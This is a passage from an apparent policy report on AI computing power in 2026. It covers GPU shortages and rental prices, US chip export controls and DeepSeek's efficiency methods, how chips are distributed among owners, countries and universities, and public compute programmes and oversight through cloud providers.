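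The market of 2026 resembles the bottom row, but that doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1. Agents also became able to do work that AI couldn't do before, which raises demand at every price and would push up rents even if the elasticity were low. Rising rents also reduce how much of an efficiency gain reaches customers. If software halves the computing a task needs while rents rise 60%, the task becomes only 20% cheaper. This could help explain why Zhu found that prices didn't fall in the first half of 2026, though the estimate for those months is too uncertain to tell.

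Epoch AI's argument would fail if buyers ran out of uses for more AI. Computing has a precedent for this. American spending on computing equipment grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept improving. If AI stalls at roughly the level of today's products, most people will eventually have all they want, and halving the computing power needed to run it will then mean buying fewer chips. If AI can replace workers in most jobs, the limit on spending is far higher. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending would have room to grow a hundredfold. The 2026 shortage shows that demand has not yet reached its limit, but not how far away that limit is.

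### Idle chips and duplicate orders

Some critics argue that the world already has enough chips but uses them badly. Sherman (2026), in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, contrasts companies that leave chips unused with startups that cannot get any. The piece is an opinion column and its 95% figure is unverified, so it is weak evidence of how many chips are idle.

Any such figure also depends on what "idle" means. The training run in the earlier cost example achieved 25% of its chips' peak speed, leaving three-quarters of their theoretical capacity unused. But it occupied every chip around the clock, so nobody else could use them.

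There is better evidence that some companies hold more capacity than they need. The October report describes companies that contract for extra computing power as insurance, and startups that overestimated demand for their products and had to resell the computing power they didn't use. A shortage encourages companies to hold spare capacity, since few would pay for it if they could rent more next week. But these reserves make demand look larger than it is. If buyers became confident of future supplies, they could release their reserves all at once, and rental prices might fall quickly.

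Orders for future capacity may be exaggerated in the same way. In November, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that several chipmakers might be planning for purchases by the same few customers, although he accepted that supply still lagged behind demand. In Britain, applications to connect to the electricity grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres. Developers apply early and for more than they expect to use, because they might lose their place if they wait.

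Investors have become doubtful too. CoreWeave's shares fell by a third between the start of the year and November. Much of the concern is about debt, since a company can rent out every chip it owns and still earn too little to repay what it borrowed.

### Forecasts of when the shortage will end

Few published forecasts show shortages easing soon. In spring 2026, Bank of America's analysts expected demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply until at least 2029. Micron's chief executive expects memory supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK Hynix has warned that shortages of high-bandwidth memory may last until 2030.

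Memory makers have an interest in forecasting a shortage, because customers who fear one sign contracts early. Still, orders and construction times give their forecasts some support. Customers had already contracted for more than 75% of Micron's deliveries for fiscal 2027, and a chip factory approved in late 2026 would open in late 2028 at the earliest.

Supply is easier to forecast than demand. If demand grew tenfold a year, no plausible construction programme could keep up. But a slowdown in sales of AI services or a loss of funding could end the shortage before the new factories open. Those factories would then add to a glut, as happened to memory makers in 2023.

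## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Most buyers of AI chips in 2026 could get them by paying more or waiting longer. Chinese developers had a further problem, because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions are a messy natural experiment in what developers can do with less hardware, because the rules kept changing and Chinese companies found other ways to get computing power.

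### The rules since 2022

The first rules covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for China, which matches the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI but has slower links between chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, barred the H800 as well. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has plenty of memory but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

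In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, BIS decided in January 2026 to judge each application separately and to limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers received. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff. The US government never approved sales to China of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

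Few of the approved chips reached mainland China. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. However, most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing was now restricting imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission.

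Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, covering the H200 and related chips. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said these shipments had stopped but did not explain why. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, far more than the recorded sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the reported number is too high.

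### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training it on 2,048 H800 chips at less than $6 million.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
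| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Doing this in 2.664 million chip-hours means running the chips at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours from general scaling formulas and concluded that V3's design follows known scaling laws.

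The total for V3 leaves out earlier research and ablations, as DeepSeek points out. Final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research and development compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute for developing V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. The total is also based on renting chips. Buying 2,048 of them at $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning ability from a separate DeepSeek model, and the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training include transferring that ability but not developing it.

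*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4, which was 21 months older, for about a tenth of the training cost. If software improved threefold a year, the lowest of the common estimates, and chips delivered 30% more performance per dollar each year, the cost should have fallen about 11-fold in that time. These trends are therefore enough to explain V3's saving.

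V3's saving in computing power over a more recent American model is more impressive. Josephson notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. This is partly because Meta chose a design that uses every weight for every token.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. At each layer, a small router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model uses only 5.5% of its weights for any one token. This lets it store what it has learned in all its weights while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, it overloads some chips and leaves others idle. To prevent this, after each training step DeepSeek slightly lowers the chance that the router will choose an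 overloaded expert and raises the chance for an underused one.

DeepSeek also compressed V3's working memory. To generate text, a language model uses stored information about every earlier token, which can fill much of a chip's memory in a long conversation. V3 stores a short summary of each token and reconstructs the needed information from it. Each chip can then serve more users or handle longer texts, so the technique mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

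A third saving came from storing and multiplying many numbers with 8 bits instead of the usual 16. The 8-bit numbers take half the space, and an H800 can process them about twice as fast. Rounding errors can spoil training, but DeepSeek says V3 was the first proof that the method works on an extremely large model.

All three techniques would also save computing power on chips that the rules never restricted. DualPipe, a scheduling method, best fits the H800's weakness, which is its slow links between chips. Experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. DualPipe sends the data for one batch while the chips are calculating on another, so the slow links add little time.

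### R1 and V4

DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Ball (2025) calls R1 the first model to publicly match OpenAI's o1. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and American technology shares fell sharply.

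DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in spring 2026. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the models' sizes and the amount of text they were trained on. The last column uses the same formula as before and excludes post-training.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
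| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Flash used about a quarter less compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base version beat the base version of V3.2, a later relative of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3. If DeepSeek had matched the fourfold yearly growth for notable models, the increase over the 16 months between V3 and V4 would have been about sixfold. A shortage of chips would explain the slower growth, but so would a decision to use more compute for post-training.

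In the V4 report, DeepSeek mostly discusses compute in terms of using less of it per token. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations that V3.2 needed to produce each new token, and 10% of the memory to store earlier tokens. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. DeepSeek wants these savings so that its models can work on longer tasks and use more inference compute on hard problems. In September it reduced memory use again with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which it calls a starting point for further scaling.

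DeepSeek is also preparing for chips other than Nvidia's. It tested a method of overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei processors, and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. This shows that part of the software works on Chinese hardware, but not which chips trained V4.

### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek estimates from standard reasoning tests that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the best American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model in April 2026 and put the lag at about 8 months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Both have an interest in the result, but the centre's estimate covers a wider range of abilities. It is also close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14.

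Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, describes the United States and China as near parity, with their top models 2.7% apart. This is compatible with a lag of months, because a difference of a few percent on a test can take months to make up. On a test that both models nearly master, even a large difference in ability will produce only a small difference in scores.

The difference in hardware is much larger. IAPS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. The estimate predates the H200 deliveries, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia, would not count as China's.

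These figures allow a rough check on whether Chinese developers are unusually efficient. Suppose frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. A developer with equally good methods and a fifth of the compute would then be about 8 months behind. If software instead improves tenfold a year, the developer would be about 5 months behind. Epoch AI measured a lag between these two estimates, which suggests that Chinese developers get about as much from their chips as American ones do. However, national totals are a crude guide to any one company's compute, and followers can copy leaders.

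### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

John Villasenor thinks the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he argues that companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not simply add more of the best chips, so they looked for better training methods. Villasenor expects China eventually to make leading chips too, giving it both the hardware and the efficient algorithms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case, though it accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

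IAPS agrees that the shortage pushed some Chinese companies to become more efficient, but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. If it were, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips, companies would sell the ones they had, and universities with little compute would produce a growing share of new algorithms. IAPS sees the opposite happening. It adds that researchers who halve the compute a model needs then train larger models too.

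The point about tariffs rebuts a stronger claim than Villasenor made, since scarcity could lead to better methods even if every company would rather have more chips. The point about larger models is harder for him to answer. Suppose an American developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, and the Chinese developer finds a method that triples its efficiency. Its disadvantage shrinks from 10-fold to 3.3-fold. If it then publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, the American developer can triple its efficiency too, and the disadvantage returns to 10-fold. If the method works better at scale and gives the American developer a fivefold gain, the disadvantage grows to almost 17-fold.

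Josephson thinks that V3's most important methods work best at scale, and therefore expects the controls to slow Chinese progress without stopping it. Statistical estimates by Mertens and colleagues rate DeepSeek as only 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, though they may have overstated V3's compute.

Neither argument settles whether the controls were worth having. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the view that they backfired and that Washington should lift them. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Congress there was some merit in the claim that they had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but none in the claim that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips. There is better evidence that separate controls on sales of chipmaking tools worked. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese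 AI*, they have significantly slowed the growth of China's own chip production.

### Other explanations for DeepSeek's success

DeepSeek was less short of chips than one might expect from the export controls. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls. Its peak 16-bit speed was about 1.5 times that of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. The H800s were also legal to buy until October 2023. V3 and R1 therefore show what a good team could do under the early, looser rules, but they are much weaker evidence of what a developer cut off from advanced chips could do.

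Other Chinese developers may have obtained banned chips. Villasenor himself mentions a robust black market. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. US officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using Blackwells. Even if the patterns are reliable, they would identify only the kind of chip, not how many a company used or whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad.

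Chinese companies commonly rented computing power from foreign data centres, which seemed to be lawful. The October 2023 rule stopped exports of advanced chips to foreign countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover a foreign data centre that sold computing time to such an entity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

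BIS moved to stop these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and now maintains that they had been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that suppliers need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The cluster that trained V3 would be 2.7 times the limit.

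Chinese developers also benefited from computing power that American companies had paid for. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot tell how much this distillation helped, but any help would mean that DeepSeek's own training compute understates the total compute behind its models. Published research certainly helped. DeepSeek's V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which Google's researchers had used in large language models years earlier. V3 also learns to predict several tokens at once, a method that Meta's researchers published in 2024. Barnett estimates that the Meta researchers' experiments used about 12% as much compute as V3's pre-training.

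DeepSeek may also have been good at saving computing power for reasons unrelated to the controls. Allen traces some of its methods to High-Flyer, since trading firms that use machine learning work hard to make their data centres faster and more efficient.

Undisclosed chips, distillation and borrowed research all make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are, which weakens Villasenor's case. They also mean the controls were leaky, so the modest gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence of what strict controls would do.

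### What would settle the dispute

A fairer test of whether chip scarcity makes developers more efficient would compare Chinese developers with developers of similar size elsewhere who can buy any chip they can afford. Comparing them with the richest American laboratories cannot isolate the effect of scarcity, because the two groups also differ in money, customers and staff, and American companies were also rationing compute by 2026. If scarcity does increase efficiency, Chinese developers should improve faster than those of similar size elsewhere in what they achieve per unit of compute, and the difference should have grown after each tightening of the rules. Measuring it would require each developer's total compute, including rented chips and experiments, which companies rarely publish.

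The rule on rented computing could provide a better test if BIS enforces it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". If IAPS is right, Chinese companies that relied on foreign data centres should fall further behind the American frontier than those that did not, while American developers apply DeepSeek's published methods on larger clusters. If Villasenor is right about the net effect, the affected companies should find enough new savings in computing to keep from falling further behind. Large models take many months to plan and train, so neither result is likely to be visible until well into 2027.

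Beijing could run the opposite test by letting in the chips held in Hong Kong. If there really are 600,000 of them, they equal about 4% of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. If Chinese developers then stopped finding unusual ways to save computing power, the shortage was probably an important cause of their earlier savings. If they kept finding them and also closed the gap with American models, the shortage had mostly been holding them back.

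## Who holds computing power and who can use it

The distribution of computing power looks different depending on whether it is measured by where the machines are, who owns them or who may use them. Chinese companies reportedly have hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong that they cannot yet use, while OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of computing power but own very little of it.

### Where the machines are

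The best-known map of where cloud customers can rent AI chips is *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), by a group of researchers centred on Oxford University. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies. These companies rent out computing by "region", a cluster of connected data centres in one area, and a customer who wants AI chips has to pick a region that offers them. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered at least one of the five Nvidia chips on the researchers' list. Of those 101, China had 27 and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions with H100s, the best chips of the time, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

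Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries "Compute North" if their cloud regions have chips suited to training models, and "Compute South" if the chips are better suited to running finished models. They call countries with no such cloud regions, which are the great majority, "Compute Deserts".

The same researchers then added three European companies, for a total of nine companies with about 70% of the world market. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI computing is on each country's territory, which nationality of company owns it, and which nationality of company designed the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips, and a New York Times article in the NZ Herald gives the nationality of the companies that ran them at the end of 2024.

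| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | None counted |

The European Union is slightly ahead in the number of AI regions on its territory, but American and Chinese companies run 95% of all the regions. American companies have 63 of their 87 outside the United States. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, including in 16 of the 19 regions that Chinese companies run abroad. The newspaper counts 32 countries with AI regions, while ITPro counts 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training. Brazil is the only one in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

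The 95% share partly reflects the choice of companies. The census covered nine American, Chinese and European providers, so it missed any Indian or Japanese ones, and it left out private clusters. It also counted a region with a few chips the same as one with thousands. Cloud companies keep their chip counts secret, but experts interviewed for the study generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. The OECD's *AI compute* now collects similar data automatically and in finer detail, but it cannot count the chips either.

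### Which companies own the chips

Epoch AI avoids that problem by starting from chip sales. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips among their buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and data on large data centres. A trade article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for most of the companies.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Approximate share of world total |
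|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | Just over 5% |

The shares for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle assume a world total of 20 million, inferred from Google's figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower total of 17.1 million, so all the shares are approximate. The trend is clearer, as the share owned by the five American companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

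China's 5% is much lower than the 15% share of AI supercomputing capacity that Epoch AI reported for May 2025. The two are not directly comparable, because the older figure covers large clusters by location and the newer one covers chips by owner. Which figure is used affects the earlier rough check on Chinese efficiency, which assumed that Chinese developers had a fifth as much compute as American ones. If they had only a fourteenth as much, developers with equally good methods should be 9 to 13 months behind, yet Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7. Chinese developers would then seem to get more out of each chip than American ones do. But Epoch's 5% leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they may just be using more chips than they own.

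Smuggling probably cannot close China's hardware gap with the United States. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but China would need millions to catch up with even one of the largest American owners. China's own chips have not closed the gap either. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*.

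Owners do not use most of this computing power to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates how much the five leading American developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
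| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million, or roughly 30% of the world total. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and posts at Google and Meta, add AI features to other products, or serve the cloud companies' many smaller customers. A country or company could therefore own a great deal of AI hardware without being close to building the most advanced AI.

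### What owners, renters and users can lose

Chip owners collect rent, get first use of their machines, and gain bargaining power, even over competitors. SpaceX develops its own AI models but rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. Google pays it $920 million a month, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026), although Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips.

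An owner of chips risks a collapse in rental prices before it has recovered what it paid for them. It also depends on a supplier for the next generation of chips, which governments can use as leverage. For example, a company in the United Arab Emirates made a deal with the Biden administration to keep out Chinese technology in return for access to technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, but a few months later the United States left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

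A renter needs far less money at the start than an owner and can still train its own models, keep the weights and move them elsewhere. But it can lose access to the machines. The provider can raise the price at the end of a contract or give the capacity to someone else, and a foreign government can forbid the rental, as the United States did in November 2026 for many Chinese customers. Renting from far away can also mean slow connections. Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a language model for African languages, rents computing outside Africa. Its staff do as much as they can in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connections are faster.

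People who only use a provider's finished model need no chips and little expertise, and they benefit from an expensive training run that someone else paid for. But the provider decides what the model will answer, how much each customer may use it and when to replace it. A researcher who has built an experiment on one version may be unable to repeat it after the provider retires that version. Users of open-weight models are safer in this respect, because nobody can take back a copy they have already downloaded, but they still need to own or rent the chips to run it.

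Many governments try to reduce these risks by bringing data centres onto their own territory. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have cloud regions in Singapore and India, among many other places, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A local data centre gives faster connections and is within reach of the country's courts and inspectors. Foreign law can still reach the data, because both the United States and China can compel their own companies to hand over data they store abroad. American companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services to worried governments. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, these services can give a country more control over its data and computing infrastructure, but often only change how it depends on the companies.

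African-owned data centres would do more to change who holds computing power, but they are small. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is spending $500 million on five of them and expects to meet only 10% to 20% of Africa's demand for AI computing.

### The gap between companies and universities

Universities in rich countries also lack computing power, though the shortage is less severe. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from a university.

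We can use the chip speed and utilisation from the earlier cost example to work out what a researcher with four good chips can still do.

| Work | Chip-hours | Time on four chips |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind the Transformer (2017) | 45 | 11 hours |
| Experiments behind Chinchilla (2022) | About 120,000 | Over 3 years |
| Experiments behind multi-token prediction (2024) | About 430,000 | 12 years |
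| One training run of 10^25 FLOP | About 11 million | Over 300 years |

A university group could therefore still test an idea like the Transformer at its original scale, but could not repeat the experiments behind some of the important findings since 2022. Many academics have worse chips than this example assumes. Links between chips let a group train a model too big for one chip, and about 70% of the academics who answered the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) had such links.

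Researchers' access to computing is more unequal than averages suggest. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of researchers who work on language, 62% of respondents had fewer than eight chips, while 15 people (6.6% of the sample) had access to 86% of all the chips. This helps explain why university and company researchers in the 2022 CSET survey reported using similar amounts of computing. Most people in both groups do fairly small projects, and the groups differ in the few very large ones. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found the same pattern in published papers. Some industry teams used hardware similar to academics', but around 30% had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

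People with few chips do not always feel short of them. In the 2023 survey, people at small companies had some of the fewest chips but reported the least trouble running their experiments. They may have chosen work that fitted their machines, as some of CSET's respondents did.

The gap in computing power matters most to independent AI safety research when researchers want to know how a large model came to behave as it does. A group with a few chips can examine the internals of a small open-weight model, train it further, or query a company's model over the internet. But to find the cause of a behaviour, researchers would ideally train two models that differ in only one respect, and no university can train such a pair at the frontier. They can run the experiment on small models, but some effects change with scale, and only someone with a large cluster can check whether a particular effect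 does. Outsiders can therefore discover that a frontier model misbehaves more easily than they can find out why, and they have to rely on the company's account of the training.

These researchers lack chips, and they also need access to the weights, training data and records of the models they want to study. More computing power would not give them that access.

### Public computing programmes

Several governments now lend or give computing power to researchers and small companies. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund offers each startup it supports up to a million chip-hours, mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). In June 2026 it doubled the computing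 power available.

That request would keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year. If SpaceXAI used all its computing capacity at the end of 2025, it could do the same work in four and a half days:

67 million chip-hours ÷ (615,000 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 4.5 days

The comparison treats each British chip-hour as equal to an hour on an H100. Because the computing is free, applicants have little reason to limit their requests, so the total probably overstates what they need. The largest award, a million chip-hours, would be enough to run the Transformer experiments more than 20,000 times, but would cover only about a third of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The scheme can help a startup adapt an existing model or build a specialised one, but not train a rival to the leading general models. It is too new to have produced many results.

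Britain plans to spend another £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. That is roughly what Google pays SpaceX for a single month.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power from government agencies and companies. Its pilot programme has the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, less than 1% of what SpaceXAI uses. Older national programmes suggest that free computing doesn't necessarily reach those who have least. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities, known as R1, accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures don't prove unfairness, because R1 universities employ many of the researchers who need large machines. But those universities also have the staff to write applications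 and get programs running on a supercomputer, and some own large machines. Harvard's Kempner Institute has more computing power than all the African-owned facilities combined in one survey of the world's largest supercomputers.

California's planned public cloud, CalCompute, has not yet provided any computing power. State law calls for it to be set up, preferably within the University of California, and requires a consortium to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027. The plan must include the cost of building and running the system, according to the text on Counsel Stack. In August 2026, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's official register of reports, still showed no plan. The programme can begin only if the legislature funds it.

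The European Union does more through its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, which gives researchers free access and planned to have 15 "AI factories" by 2026. These combine supercomputers with help for users. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI Is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language* puts the programme's budget at about $2 billion, while others put it at €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, perhaps because they count different parts of the programme. Even the larger sum, spread over seven years, is little more than 1% of the $690 billion that ICTworks expects the four largest American cloud and data-centre companies to spend in 2026 alone.

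None of these programmes matches the computing power of the frontier companies. They make more sense as a way to pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as checking published results or studying the risks of existing models. For that purpose, giving a few groups enough chips for a large experiment might be better than giving everybody a little. That would make the distribution more unequal and give the committee that chose the groups considerable power over the field.

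### When money and chips are not enough

The public could not buy access to some of the most capable AI of 2026. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to break into or defend computer systems. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

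A bank with ten thousand idle chips cannot run Astra on them, because OpenAI keeps the weights. It also cannot buy the full service unless it is in the group of testers. It could run a weaker open-weight model on its chips, but to build one equal to Astra it would have to match OpenAI's research and data as well as its hardware.

The restriction has a good reason, since attackers could use the same tools as defenders to find weaknesses. But it means a private company decides which defenders get the best tools first. A large, well-connected organisation is probably more likely to get access than a small hospital, and those left out may face attackers who have stolen similar tools or built their own.

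Governments can also withdraw permission to use AI models. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* claims that an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for users worldwide. Axon is a consultancy and was promoting its own paper, so this is weak evidence for such a drastic event. The legal risk is still plausible, because a company has to obey the government of the country where it is based, wherever its customers are.

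### Danger and oversight

The argument that concentration is dangerous starts from this dependence. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) argues that governments have become tenants of three cloud companies, which by Commuri's figure control 63% of global capacity. A failure or dispute at one of them could first hurt businesses, then stop public services, and finally leave a government with legal authority but without the machines it needs to exercise it. Commuri writes about cloud computing in general rather than AI, and a government can keep its most important systems on its own machines. But a backup becomes harder to keep as officials hand more decisions to AI models, because it would need a model as good as the rented one.

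Concentrated computing power would become more dangerous if AI systems took over most research and office work. A company could then expand its workforce by adding chips, faster than any rival that had to hire people. It would also need the cooperation of fewer employees. This possibility makes the distribution of chips a more serious political question than that of most industrial machinery, though it depends on AI replacing people far more completely than it has so far.

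The opposing argument is that a few large owners are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already subsidise computing power, restrict its export and require developers to report training runs above a certain size. Cloud companies could help enforce such rules, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats them as intermediaries between regulators and developers. The training run in the earlier cost example would occupy ten thousand chips for weeks, so the company renting out the chips would almost certainly notice. It could check who the customer was and report the run to a regulator without seeing the data or the model.

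Only some governments could use this method. Lehdonvirta told Time that a state can enforce compliance if the machines are on its territory, but most countries have none to inspect. Google and Amazon would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be reporting on customers that compete with their own AI laboratories. Nobody outside Google would be reporting on its use of its own chips.

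Because computing power has so few owners, rules about its use are easy to enforce, whether they require safety tests or cut off a political opponent's access. Much therefore depends on who can make the rules and who can challenge them. A duty to report large training runs would provide much of the information needed for oversight, while giving the authorities much less power than a right to switch customers off.

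Such a duty would have to cover more than the five largest owners. Other owners hold 29% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, and a developer who wanted to avoid attention would need ten thousand of them.

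## What falling costs do for leaders, followers and people at risk

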